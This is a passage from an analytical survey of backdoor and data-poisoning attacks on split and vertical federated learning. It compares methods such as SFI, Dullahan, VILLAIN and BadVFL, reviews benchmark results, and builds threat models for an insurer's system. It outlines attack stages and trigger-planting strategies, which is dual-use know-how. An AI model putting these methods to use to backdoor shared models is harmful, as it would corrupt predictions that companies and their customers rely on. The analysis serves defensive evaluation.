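$$\ell_{comb} = \alpha\,\ell_{honest} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{surrogate} .$$

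The formula suggests why this is a weak attack. The surrogate's loss doesn't depend on the honest client's output $z$, so the gradient for the honest client is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{comb}}{\partial z} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial \ell_{honest}}{\partial z} .$$

That is the ordinary gradient on a smaller scale. The server's layers learn the trigger as the surrogate encodes it, but nothing trains the honest client's layers to encode it the same way. The more layers the client runs, the less likely the two encodings are to match.

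The results fit this explanation. Tajalli and colleagues tried cutting the network at three places. On MNIST, the attack often worked at the first two, with a success rate of up to 100%, but it failed almost everywhere with one of the three network designs. At the third place, where the client runs the most layers, the attack also failed completely with another design, although it had worked well with that design at the earlier cuts. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded only in scattered cases, many of them with a single client.

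Their second attack uses an autoencoder trained to turn the client's output for a clean image into the output for the same image with a trigger. To train it, the server builds two copies of the whole system, one clean and one backdoored, and collects matching pairs of outputs. It then places the autoencoder between the honest clients and its own layers. Tajalli and colleagues judged both attacks unsuccessful overall and concluded that split learning is highly resistant to them.

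In *Chronic Poisoning*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues report a much more effective attack by a server with less information. The attack's three stages are Steal, Finetune and Implant (SFI).

1. While the clients train normally, the server uses its own layers and a small public dataset, part of it with triggers, to train a shadow copy of the clients' layers.
2. The server fine-tunes the shadow copy and its own layers together, without the clients.
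3. It freezes both and trains a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the clients' outputs from the shadow copy's. The gradients it returns now push the clients' layers to fool the discriminator as well as to classify correctly.

The attack success rate was 92.8% on MNIST with 500 samples, 97.4% on Fashion-MNIST with 750 and 91.8% on CIFAR-10 with 2,500. The server doesn't need to know the design of the clients' layers. The third stage probably matters most, because it trains those layers to imitate a model that recognises the trigger, which the surrogate attack never does. The two papers' set-ups also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

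Yu and colleagues describe their server as semi-honest, or honest-but-curious. But a server that returns gradients for an objective other than the agreed one has broken the protocol, even if the client doesn't notice.

Pu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Dullahan*, argue that a client could detect such gradients, and they designed an attack that does not alter the gradients. The attacker is again the server, but it holds only the middle layers of the network. The client keeps the first and last layers and the labels, so the server has neither the features of a passive party nor the labels of an active one.

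This server follows the protocol throughout training and records what the client sends. After training, it uses auxiliary data to train an imitation of the client's first layers, and uses the imitation to estimate what a trigger would look like when it reaches the middle layers. It has no labels, so it clusters embeddings to find a typical one for the target class. It then retrains its own layers to map the trigger close to that embedding, using the recorded data to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Although the attacker acts only after training, this is a backdoor in the narrow sense, because the trigger depends on weights that the attacker has changed.

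| | Tajalli and colleagues | SFI | Dullahan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server has the labels | yes | yes | no |
| Server runs | all later layers | all later layers | middle layers only |
| Knows the design of the client's layers | yes | no | tested with and without |
| Extra data | as much as a client has | 500 to 2,500 samples | about 10% of the training set |
| Means of attack | poisoned training of its own layers | altered gradients | changes to its own layers after training |

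These results provide little evidence about attacks by a dishonest insurer. To copy SFI, the insurer would need a few hundred activity records like the wearable maker's, which it could perhaps collect by giving its staff the device. But it doesn't need to train the maker's bottom model to recognise a trigger, because it can add a pattern to the embedding after receiving it.

### Passive parties that cooperate

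The wearable maker and the healthcare centre could help each other by pooling what they know to work out the labels and by both sending triggers.

Pooling data helps most when neither partner's data alone reveal the class, as in the example of exercise and heart conditions. Together, the two partners can sort the customers into four groups, each containing only one risk class. They could then use one labelled customer from each group to infer everyone else's label.

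The multi-attacker version of BadVFL (Naseri et al.) involves a limited form of cooperation, in which one adversary controls several passive parties. These parties share auxiliary data, infer labels separately, vote on the results and then each add part of the trigger. In a CIFAR-10 test with ten parties, two of them malicious, the attackers split a 5 × 5 pixel trigger into 5 × 3 and 5 × 2 pieces.

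| | ASR | MTA |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, whole trigger | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| Two attackers, divided trigger | 78.2% | 80.3% |

The second attacker barely raised the attack's success rate, but it reduced the loss of accuracy from 6.6 points to 3.8, compared with 84.1% accuracy without an attack. Naseri and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to each party altering less of its data. Voting can't have helped much, because two voters either agree or tie.

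Lee and colleagues assume far more cooperation. By default, five of ten clients are malicious. They exchange raw features over their own network and know the labels of several hundred samples. Each trains a model to recognise the target class, and the group poisons only samples that more than half of its members have identified as belonging to that class. All this happens before joint training starts, so the attackers don't need the server's gradients to infer labels.

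In one version of the attack, every attacker has its own small trigger. Agreeing on which samples to poison made a large difference there:

| Dataset | ASR with a vote | ASR without |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73.7% | 0.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.6% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 34.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 74.0% | 24.0% |

Without a vote, the attackers often poison different samples, so the network rarely sees the full set of triggers together. The averages combine very uneven results. Lee and colleagues report 25 ± 50 for Fashion-MNIST without a vote, which would fit one complete success and three failures in four runs.

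The attack usually grew stronger with more attackers, even though the total area of the trigger stayed the same. More attackers also control more of the top model's input, so cooperation may not explain the whole gain. The success rate also tended to rise when each attacker could exchange data with more of the others. Lee and colleagues support this with a theorem about training under attack. It bounds how far the model may remain from a point where the gradient is zero, and for $K$ parties, server included, the bound contains the term

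$$2K\,\delta(\rho) ,$$

where $\delta$ limits how much the attackers distort the gradients and $\rho$ measures how well connected they are. The theorem doesn't prove that $\delta$ grows with $\rho$, which Lee and colleagues argue on intuitive grounds. It also concerns the training of the model, not the success of the trigger.

This group infers labels without gradients, so its attack is less affected when the server adds noise to the gradients. On CIFAR-10, noise lowered its ASR only from 94.0% to 89.5%, while the ASR of VILLAIN, which Lee and colleagues adapted for several attackers, fell from 67.1% to 2.3%. The noise also lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under their own attack from 58.2% to 47.8%, although they say the server can add it without significantly affecting accuracy. Their claim does hold on MNIST.

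Lee and colleagues are thinking of hijacked drones and sensors, and one intruder might well control half of these devices. Two companies would find it harder to collude, because they would have to exchange the customer records that they adopted vertical federated learning to keep apart, and each would give the other evidence of a crime.

### Shared and conflicting targets

Suppose an applicant is high risk, and the top model's score for "low" is 3 points below its score for "high". Each partner's trigger can move this margin by 2 points. With a linear top model, the effects add up:

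| Triggers sent | Margin for "low" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | high |
| Maker aims for "low" | −1 | high |
| Both aim for "low" | +1 | low |
| Maker aims for "low", centre for "high" | −3 | high |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on NUS-WIDE with five parties and two classes. Two attackers with the same target had a substantially higher attack success rate than one alone, while attackers with different targets interfered with each other and did significantly worse.

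With only two classes, different targets are always opposites, so this is a severe form of conflict. If both attackers send their triggers for the same sample, at most one can succeed. Real attackers unaware of each other would rarely choose the same applicant, so their triggers could usually conflict only through what the network learned in training. There might be less conflict with more classes.

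Attackers with a shared target had nearly the same ASR with defences as without them. When the targets conflicted, a defence could even help one of the attackers. Zhao and colleagues give the example of VFLIP, which may suppress one backdoor while the other becomes more successful. In the linear example, removing the centre's embedding would also remove the push towards "high" that cancels the maker's trigger.

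A broken model could also explain this result. VFLIP's other results suggest that it makes the NUS-WIDE model predict one class for every sample. If so, the attacker targeting that class would score 100% and the other 0% regardless of their triggers, without any interaction between the attackers.

### What "one party" leaves out

"One party" refers to one position in the protocol, and a single attacker may control more than one. An intruder who breaks into a cloud provider used by both the wearable maker and the healthcare centre controls both parties, and a common owner could also direct both. This kind of collusion is impossible with only one passive party. The main threat model can reasonably leave it out when the parties are two or three independent companies on separate systems, but not when they are dozens of sensors of the same make.

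Leaving the active party out of the list of possible attackers is reasonable if it is the main user of its own predictions and bears the consequences of errors, but less so if a regulator, a reinsurer or another partner relies on those predictions.

The phrase also rules out help from inside the active party, which may be the easiest collusion to arrange. An employee of the insurer could give the wearable maker a list of low-risk customers. The maker would then not have to infer any labels, and the two companies would not need to exchange health or activity records. A study of a lone passive party can reasonably exclude this case, but an insurer should still control who can export its labels.

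Researchers who test defences have less reason to assume a single attacker, particularly if the defence relies on the parties checking one another. Suppose the insurer contributes its application forms and uses VFLIP's voting rule, while the maker and the centre both send embeddings typical of a low-risk customer. The false embeddings agree with each other but conflict with the forms, so each partner's embedding receives one vote against it and the insurer's receives two. The defence then discards the only genuine embedding. VFLIP excludes this case by assuming that attackers are a minority, which means only one attacker among three parties.

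## What remains of the attacks under realistic assumptions

Most reported attack success rates (ASRs) come from the papers that proposed the attacks. Zhao and colleagues built BVBench to run nine attacks by passive parties under the same conditions.

### Nine attacks in one setting

Set-ups vary across the original papers, with top models of one to four layers and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. More than half of the methods had no official code, so Zhao and colleagues had to reimplement many of them from the descriptions.

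The benchmark uses the same network for every attack on a given dataset. Training lasts 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 and uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The top model always has two layers. The bottom models are ResNet-18 for images and a small fully connected network for tables.

Zhao and colleagues keep CIFAR-10 to check their versions of the attacks against published results, although its images have to be divided artificially. They add five datasets whose features divide naturally between parties.

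| Dataset | Type of data | Parties | Classes | Samples | ASR of a trigger with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | images | 2 | 10 | 60,000 | 10% |
| Satellite | images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 | 25% |
| KUHAR | tabular | 2 | 18 | 20,750 | 5.6% |
| PTB-XL | mixed | 3 | 5 | 16,244 | 20% |
| Vehicle | tabular | 2 | 3 | 78,823 | 33.3% |
| NUS-WIDE | tabular | 5 | 2 | 269,648 | 50% |

Vehicle is the closest to the insurer's system, since it is tabular and has two parties and three classes.

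Even natural splits may be tidier than the data companies have. Wu and colleagues sampled 1,000 databases from a public collection and examined which pairs could in principle train a model together. In two thirds of the pairs, one database had less than half as many columns as the other. Only 0.2% of the pairs had records that matched completely, and about 71% shared some columns but had no exactly matching records. If the insurer could only guess which activity record belonged to which customer, the wearable maker couldn't be sure whose label had shaped a gradient. However, the databases come from Wikidata, and companies that share customers can often match them by phone number or another ID.

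### What the benchmark assumes the attacker knows

Zhao and colleagues also propose a practical threat model. The attacker has the usual powers of a passive party but must succeed "without prior knowledge of the ML task". The attacker therefore doesn't know what the classes mean, how many there are, or the label of even one sample. They conclude that "no existing attacks remain feasible" under this rule.

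That conclusion comes from comparing the attacks' stated requirements with the rule, and it depends on whether LFBA needs labels, which is disputed. The experiments instead give each attack the label knowledge it requires and measure how well it then works. A high score in the benchmark therefore doesn't mean that the attack satisfies the practical threat model, while a low score means that it failed even with that knowledge.

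The rule strictly limits what the attacker knows but places few other limits on it. The attacker may send any embedding, receives a gradient for every sample, and takes part from the first epoch to the last prediction.

### What a trigger with no effect scores

Because the benchmark's ASR includes true members of the target class, a trigger that does nothing scores $1/C$ if the classifier is perfect. For an imperfect classifier, the score depends on the target. Suppose the insurer's model, without any trigger, sorts customers like this:

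| True class | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Medium | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| High | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Average over the true classes | 51.7% | 26.3% | 22.0% |

The last row shows the ASR that a trigger with no effect would have for each possible target class. For the target "low", this ASR is 51.7%, because the model already misclassifies many customers as "low".

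The three averages add up to 100%, so their mean is 33.3%. This works for any classifier, because every sample gets exactly one prediction:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t}\text{ASR}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t} P(\text{prediction } t \mid \text{true class } c) = \frac{1}{C} .$$

The benchmark's main figures appear to be such means over all targets. Averaged over the nine attacks, they match the undefended ASRs in the defence experiments, which Zhao and colleagues describe as averages over target classes. The right baseline for them is therefore $1/C$, however accurate the model is. (Strictly, this assumes that the untriggered predictions are the same whichever class the attacker aims for.)

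To compare datasets, one can calculate how much of the possible gain over this baseline an attack achieved:

$$s = \frac{\text{ASR} - 1/C}{1 - 1/C} .$$

$s$ is 0 for a trigger with no effect and 1 for one that always works. An ASR of 70% corresponds to an $s$ of 0.67 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.40 on NUS-WIDE.

### How the attacks did

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
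|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackSplitVFL | 88.04% | 100.00% | 72.11% | 98.84% | 87.61% | 82.04% |
| LMP | 92.04% | 69.35% | 36.36% | 58.30% | 96.19% | 99.97% |
| LFBA | 26.33% | 21.08% | 7.86% | 78.37% | 95.06% | 98.36% |
| BadVFL (Xuan et al.) | 57.19% | 26.23% | 6.76% | 73.60% | 93.27% | 99.15% |
| PMP | 49.59% | 29.84% | 42.46% | 32.89% | 90.60% | 94.30% |
| HijackVFL | 64.12% | 38.93% | 7.82% | 28.75% | 89.56% | 96.30% |
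| BAEVFL | 68.11% | 27.52% | 5.56% | 27.85% | 33.33% | 69.95% |
| VILLAIN | 9.99% | 15.10% | 0.04% | 26.34% | 40.87% | 55.27% |
| BadVFL (Naseri et al.) | 15.49% | 7.92% | 5.31% | 20.38% | 36.64% | 49.86% |
| *Trigger with no effect* | *10%* | *25%* | *5.6%* | *20%* | *33.3%* | *50%* |

On the five realistic datasets, the nine attacks produced 45 results. In 18 of them the trigger achieved at least half of the possible gain, and in 23 it achieved less than a fifth. VILLAIN and BadVFL (Naseri et al.) had little or no effect on any of the datasets. VILLAIN's average over the five was 27.5%, while a trigger with no effect would average 26.8%.

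Zhao and colleagues write that no attack performs consistently well across datasets. This slightly understates the performance of BackSplitVFL, whose lowest ASR was 72.11%, on an 18-class task where the baseline is 5.6%. They also call LFBA the best-performing attack in the benchmark, although BackSplitVFL and LMP had higher averages.

The two most successful attacks, BackSplitVFL and LMP, are also among those that get the most help. They use only samples whose labels they are given, whereas VILLAIN and both BadVFLs must infer most of the labels they use. Errors in these inferences may be why VILLAIN's ASR on KUHAR was far below the baseline. If most of the samples it selected belonged to classes other than the target, the network would have learned to associate the trigger with those classes.

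Twelve of the 18 good results are on Vehicle and NUS-WIDE, which have only three and two classes, respectively. On Vehicle, six of the nine attacks achieved between 81% and 94% of the possible gain. Overall, the benchmark shows that attacks do much worse on realistic data than their papers suggest, but this shouldn't reassure an insurer with a three-class model. A partner with the label knowledge these six attacks need might well succeed, unless the insurer noticed the unusual embeddings that successful attacks tend to produce.

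BAEVFL's scores on KUHAR and Vehicle equal $1/C$ to two decimal places. A trigger with no effect would explain this, but so would a trigger that sends every sample to the same class, whichever class the attacker targets. With the second kind of trigger, the attacker could control the prediction but could not choose the class. On Vehicle, it would score 100% for one target and 0% for the other two, an average of 33.33%. BAEVFL's ASR on Vehicle jumped between 100% and 0% from one epoch to another, which fits this second explanation.

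### The cost to ordinary predictions

An attack should also leave main-task accuracy (MTA) almost unchanged. In several cases it did not.

| Dataset | MTA without attack | Lowest MTA under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.47% | 71.53% | VILLAIN |
| Satellite | 66.76% | 53.37% | BadVFL (Naseri et al.) |
| KUHAR | 62.93% | 12.43% | VILLAIN |
| PTB-XL | 43.93% | 26.15% | VILLAIN |
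| Vehicle | 83.45% | 83.57% | BackSplitVFL |
| NUS-WIDE | 78.42% | 78.00% | BadVFL (Xuan et al.) |

VILLAIN lowered MTA on CIFAR-10 by almost five points, although Zhao and colleagues write that all attacks preserve MTA there. On KUHAR, four other attacks each lowered MTA by over 20 points. Of these, BAEVFL, BadVFL (Xuan et al.) and LFBA barely changed the ASR, so they damaged the model without giving the attacker control over it.

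MTA here is macro-F1, so these figures are hard to compare with the small losses in the original papers. But a fall from 62.93% to 12.43% would be serious by any metric, and the insurer would discard such a model before using it.

### Why VILLAIN fell from 98.68% to 9.99%

Bai and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 98.68% for VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 with two parties. The benchmark also uses two parties and the same batch size, but its figure is 9.99%, which is what one would expect from a trigger with no effect.

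| | Original paper | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom model | VGG16 | ResNet-18 |
| Embedding | 64 numbers | 512 numbers |
| Top model | 3 layers | 2 layers |
| Optimiser | SGD, learning rate 0.01 | Adam, learning rate 0.001 |
| ASR | 98.68% | 9.99% |

The definition of ASR can't explain the gap. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so including or leaving out the target class changes the score by at most ten points.

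The type of network is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bai and colleagues tried five kinds of bottom model on CIFAR-10, and the lowest ASR was 95.02%, with ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family as the benchmark's. They also tried top models with three to seven layers, which all gave at least 96.83%. They did not test a two-layer top model, but removing one layer seems unlikely to defeat the attack completely.

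Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the shared configuration and note that even changing the optimiser can favour certain methods. The optimiser may matter especially for VILLAIN, whose attacker raises its own learning rate during ordinary training. A rate that works with SGD can be far too high for Adam. If the benchmark kept the original rate, the attacker's bottom model may have trained badly, which would also help explain the drop in MTA.

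Reused settings could have caused other problems. A trigger of VILLAIN's original length would cover a much smaller part of a 512-number embedding. On CIFAR-10, VILLAIN swaps about one embedding in nine in every batch. Doing the same on KUHAR, which has 18 classes, would often replace a sample's embedding with one from another class.

An error in reproducing the attack is also possible. Zhao and colleagues say they contacted the original authors when they could not match published results. VILLAIN also did badly in the four-party tests by Liu, Lou and colleagues, but label inference was much poorer in those tests. Finding the cause would require starting from the original set-up and changing one setting at a time.

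Even without an explanation, the result matters because the wearable maker doesn't choose the insurer's optimiser or top model. If VILLAIN needs particular settings, the maker can succeed only if the insurer happens to use them. But a failure in one configuration is weak evidence that the insurer is safe, because its own settings might suit the attack.

### The advantage of a common target class

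Zhao and colleagues repeated each attack on Satellite with each class as the target. Almost all had their highest ASR when the target was the most common class. The imbalance grew when an attacker planted triggers for all four classes at once. BackSplitVFL then had an ASR of 100% for the most common class and failed completely for the other three.

Part of this advantage comes from the baseline. An imperfect model tends to over-predict the common class, so even a trigger with no effect scores higher when that class is the target, as happened with "low" in the insurer's example. But triggers probably do work better for the common class. A trigger for a rare class has to overcome the model's bias against predicting it, and a vector that only makes the model uncertain may lead it to predict the common class.

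This helps the wearable maker, whose target is the insurer's most common class. Common targets are also the easiest to label by guessing. An average over all targets therefore probably underestimates the danger from this attacker and overestimates the danger from a rival who wants to get healthy applicants classified as high risk. However, the per-class results come from one small dataset with sixteen parties, so the size of the effect might be quite different in the insurer's system.

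### What the benchmark leaves out

BVBench covers only neural networks and tasks in which every sample has exactly one label. Real systems may use decision trees or predict several things at once. The benchmark doesn't include the embedding replacement attack that Liu, Lou and colleagues published in February 2026. That attack needs labelled samples, so it doesn't fit the practical threat model either, but it avoids the poisoning stage, where most of the benchmark's attacks went wrong.

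The shared configuration is a limitation as well as a strength, because a real insurer would presumably tune its network to its own data. A macro-F1 of 43.93% on PTB-XL suggests that some of the benchmark's models are weak even without an attack. This matters because attacks that infer labels from embeddings need a bottom model that has learned to separate the classes.

### Who would attack

Attack papers usually assume a malicious participant, with little explanation of its motive. Bai and colleagues note that vertical split learning is usually a project of "a few big companies". The insurer knows who its partners are, has contracts with them, and can keep every embedding they send. If the insurer later finds a manipulated embedding, it knows which company's system the embedding came from.

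An openly hostile wearable maker would risk losing its contract, damaging its reputation and facing a fraud case to get some applicants cheaper policies. It might take that risk if the system paid it according to how much its data influenced the predictions, which is the motive Pang and colleagues suggest. Otherwise the gain looks small for a large company.

An employee of the maker has different incentives from the company, because he could sell low-risk classifications to applicants and keep the money while the company bears most of the risk. An intruder has even less reason to care about the contract. A partner controlled by an insider or intruder therefore seems more likely than a dishonest company, though this conclusion is based on incentives rather than recorded cases.

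*Back to the Drawing Board (2021)*, a study of which poisoning attacks are practical in horizontal federated learning, points out, however, that people skilled enough to run malicious training code on many phones could make money more simply, for example through stealing login details, bank fraud or ransomware. An intruder at the wearable maker could likewise sell the health data. Among large corporations, the paper counts only data poisoning as practical, not direct manipulation of model updates. Its conclusions don't transfer directly, because it deals with attacks meant to make a model worse in general, but they are a reason to consider an intruder who can only edit activity records.

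The employee could also commit a simpler fraud by giving the applicant a false activity record that shows daily exercise, without planting a trigger. This may be enough if the model relies heavily on activity data. A backdoor is worth the extra effort mainly when the medical records would still make the applicant high risk, because the backdoor is meant to override them.

Real deployments offer little evidence on any of this, partly because there are few of them. Examples such as Bai and colleagues' bank, which adds shopping or phone-bill data to its credit scoring, show what kind of company takes part. The attack papers' evidence about backdoors comes from the researchers' own experiments, not from incidents in working systems.

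### Two threat models for the insurer

The permissive threat model below is suitable for testing a defence, which should hold against a strong attacker, and the strict one for testing whether an attack is practical. In both, the wearable maker and the healthcare centre are the only passive parties.

| | Permissive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The wearable company itself. The insurer can't rule out dishonest management. | One employee of the company, or an intruder. The company has too much to lose. |
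| Goal | "Low risk" for any applicant, at a cost of up to two points of MTA. The insurer doesn't know how accurate an honestly trained model would be. | "Low risk" for a few high-risk applicants, with no noticeable loss of MTA. These applicants would pay most, and a poor model would invite questions. |
| Task and labels | Knows the three classes and one customer in each. Staff with policies could supply the labels. | Guesses that the model predicts health risk and that most customers are low risk. The insurer has no reason to disclose labels. |
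| Gradients and predictions | Sees a gradient for every customer and the decisions on applicants it recruits. The basic protocol returns the gradients, and applicants learn the decisions. | Sees neither. The parties encrypt their messages, and access to a database doesn't include access to the training system. |
| Control | Features, embeddings and its own training. The company runs its own software. | Activity records only. More people can edit a database than can change the training code. |
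| Input share | Half of the top model's input. The insurer contributes no features. | A third. The insurer adds its application forms. |
| Presence | All of training and every prediction. The contract requires both. | One retraining and some months of applications. The company may discover the intruder or dismiss the employee. |
| Knowledge of defences | Knows the algorithm but not the thresholds. The parties negotiated the system's design. | Knows nothing. The insurer can check embeddings without telling its partners. |

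*Back to the Drawing Board* gives a reason to allow the permissive model's two-point loss of MTA, even though that loss may seem large. If an attack holds a model at 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, the model's owner has no benchmark to compare it with and may think 80% is the best it can do. This argument is weaker when the insurer has a version of the model from before the attack.

Unlike the model that Zhao and colleagues propose, the strict model allows the attacker to guess the task, because a company that supplies activity data to an insurer can hardly avoid doing so. But it doesn't allow the attacker to control the embeddings, see the gradients or have permanent access, all of which Zhao and colleagues allow.

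The permissive attacker can meet the requirements of most published attacks, although BackSplitVFL and LMP would require a few more labelled customers than this attacker has. None of the nine attacks works as published for the strict attacker. BAEVFL comes closest, since it's meant for encrypted protocols and puts its trigger in the features. However, it still requires the attacker to know some target-class samples, and it infers further labels from embeddings that an attacker with access only to the database doesn't have.

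### What the strict attacker could still try

The employee can't tell how the insurer has classified any particular customer, but he can still infer from activity data that people who exercise every day are probably low risk more often than the average customer. He could add a trigger to their records and hide their real activity, so that the network has to learn from the trigger.

How well this works depends on $q$, the share of the group that really is low risk. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that there are only two classes, that the other parties' data $x_2$ look the same in this group as in the rest of each class, and that the network learns to weigh the evidence correctly. The odds that it gives a triggered applicant are then

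$$\frac{P(\text{low})}{P(\text{high})} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{P(x_2 \mid \text{low})}{P(x_2 \mid \text{high})} .$$

Say the applicant's medical record is 50 times as common among high-risk customers as among low-risk ones.

| Share of the triggered group that is low risk | Odds from the trigger | Predicted probability of "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (customers chosen at random) | 4 to 1 | 7% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 28% |
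| 99% | 99 to 1 | 66% |

The attack succeeds only if more than about 98% of the group is low risk. For an applicant whose record is only ten times as common among high-risk customers, about 91% would be enough. These thresholds are rough because a real network may rely on the trigger more than the evidence justifies, or may fail to learn it from few samples.

The employee could perhaps find a group that is 91% low risk, particularly if 80% of all customers are low risk. But he has no labels to check the group against, and he would learn whether the trigger works only when an applicant who bought it from him gets an offer.
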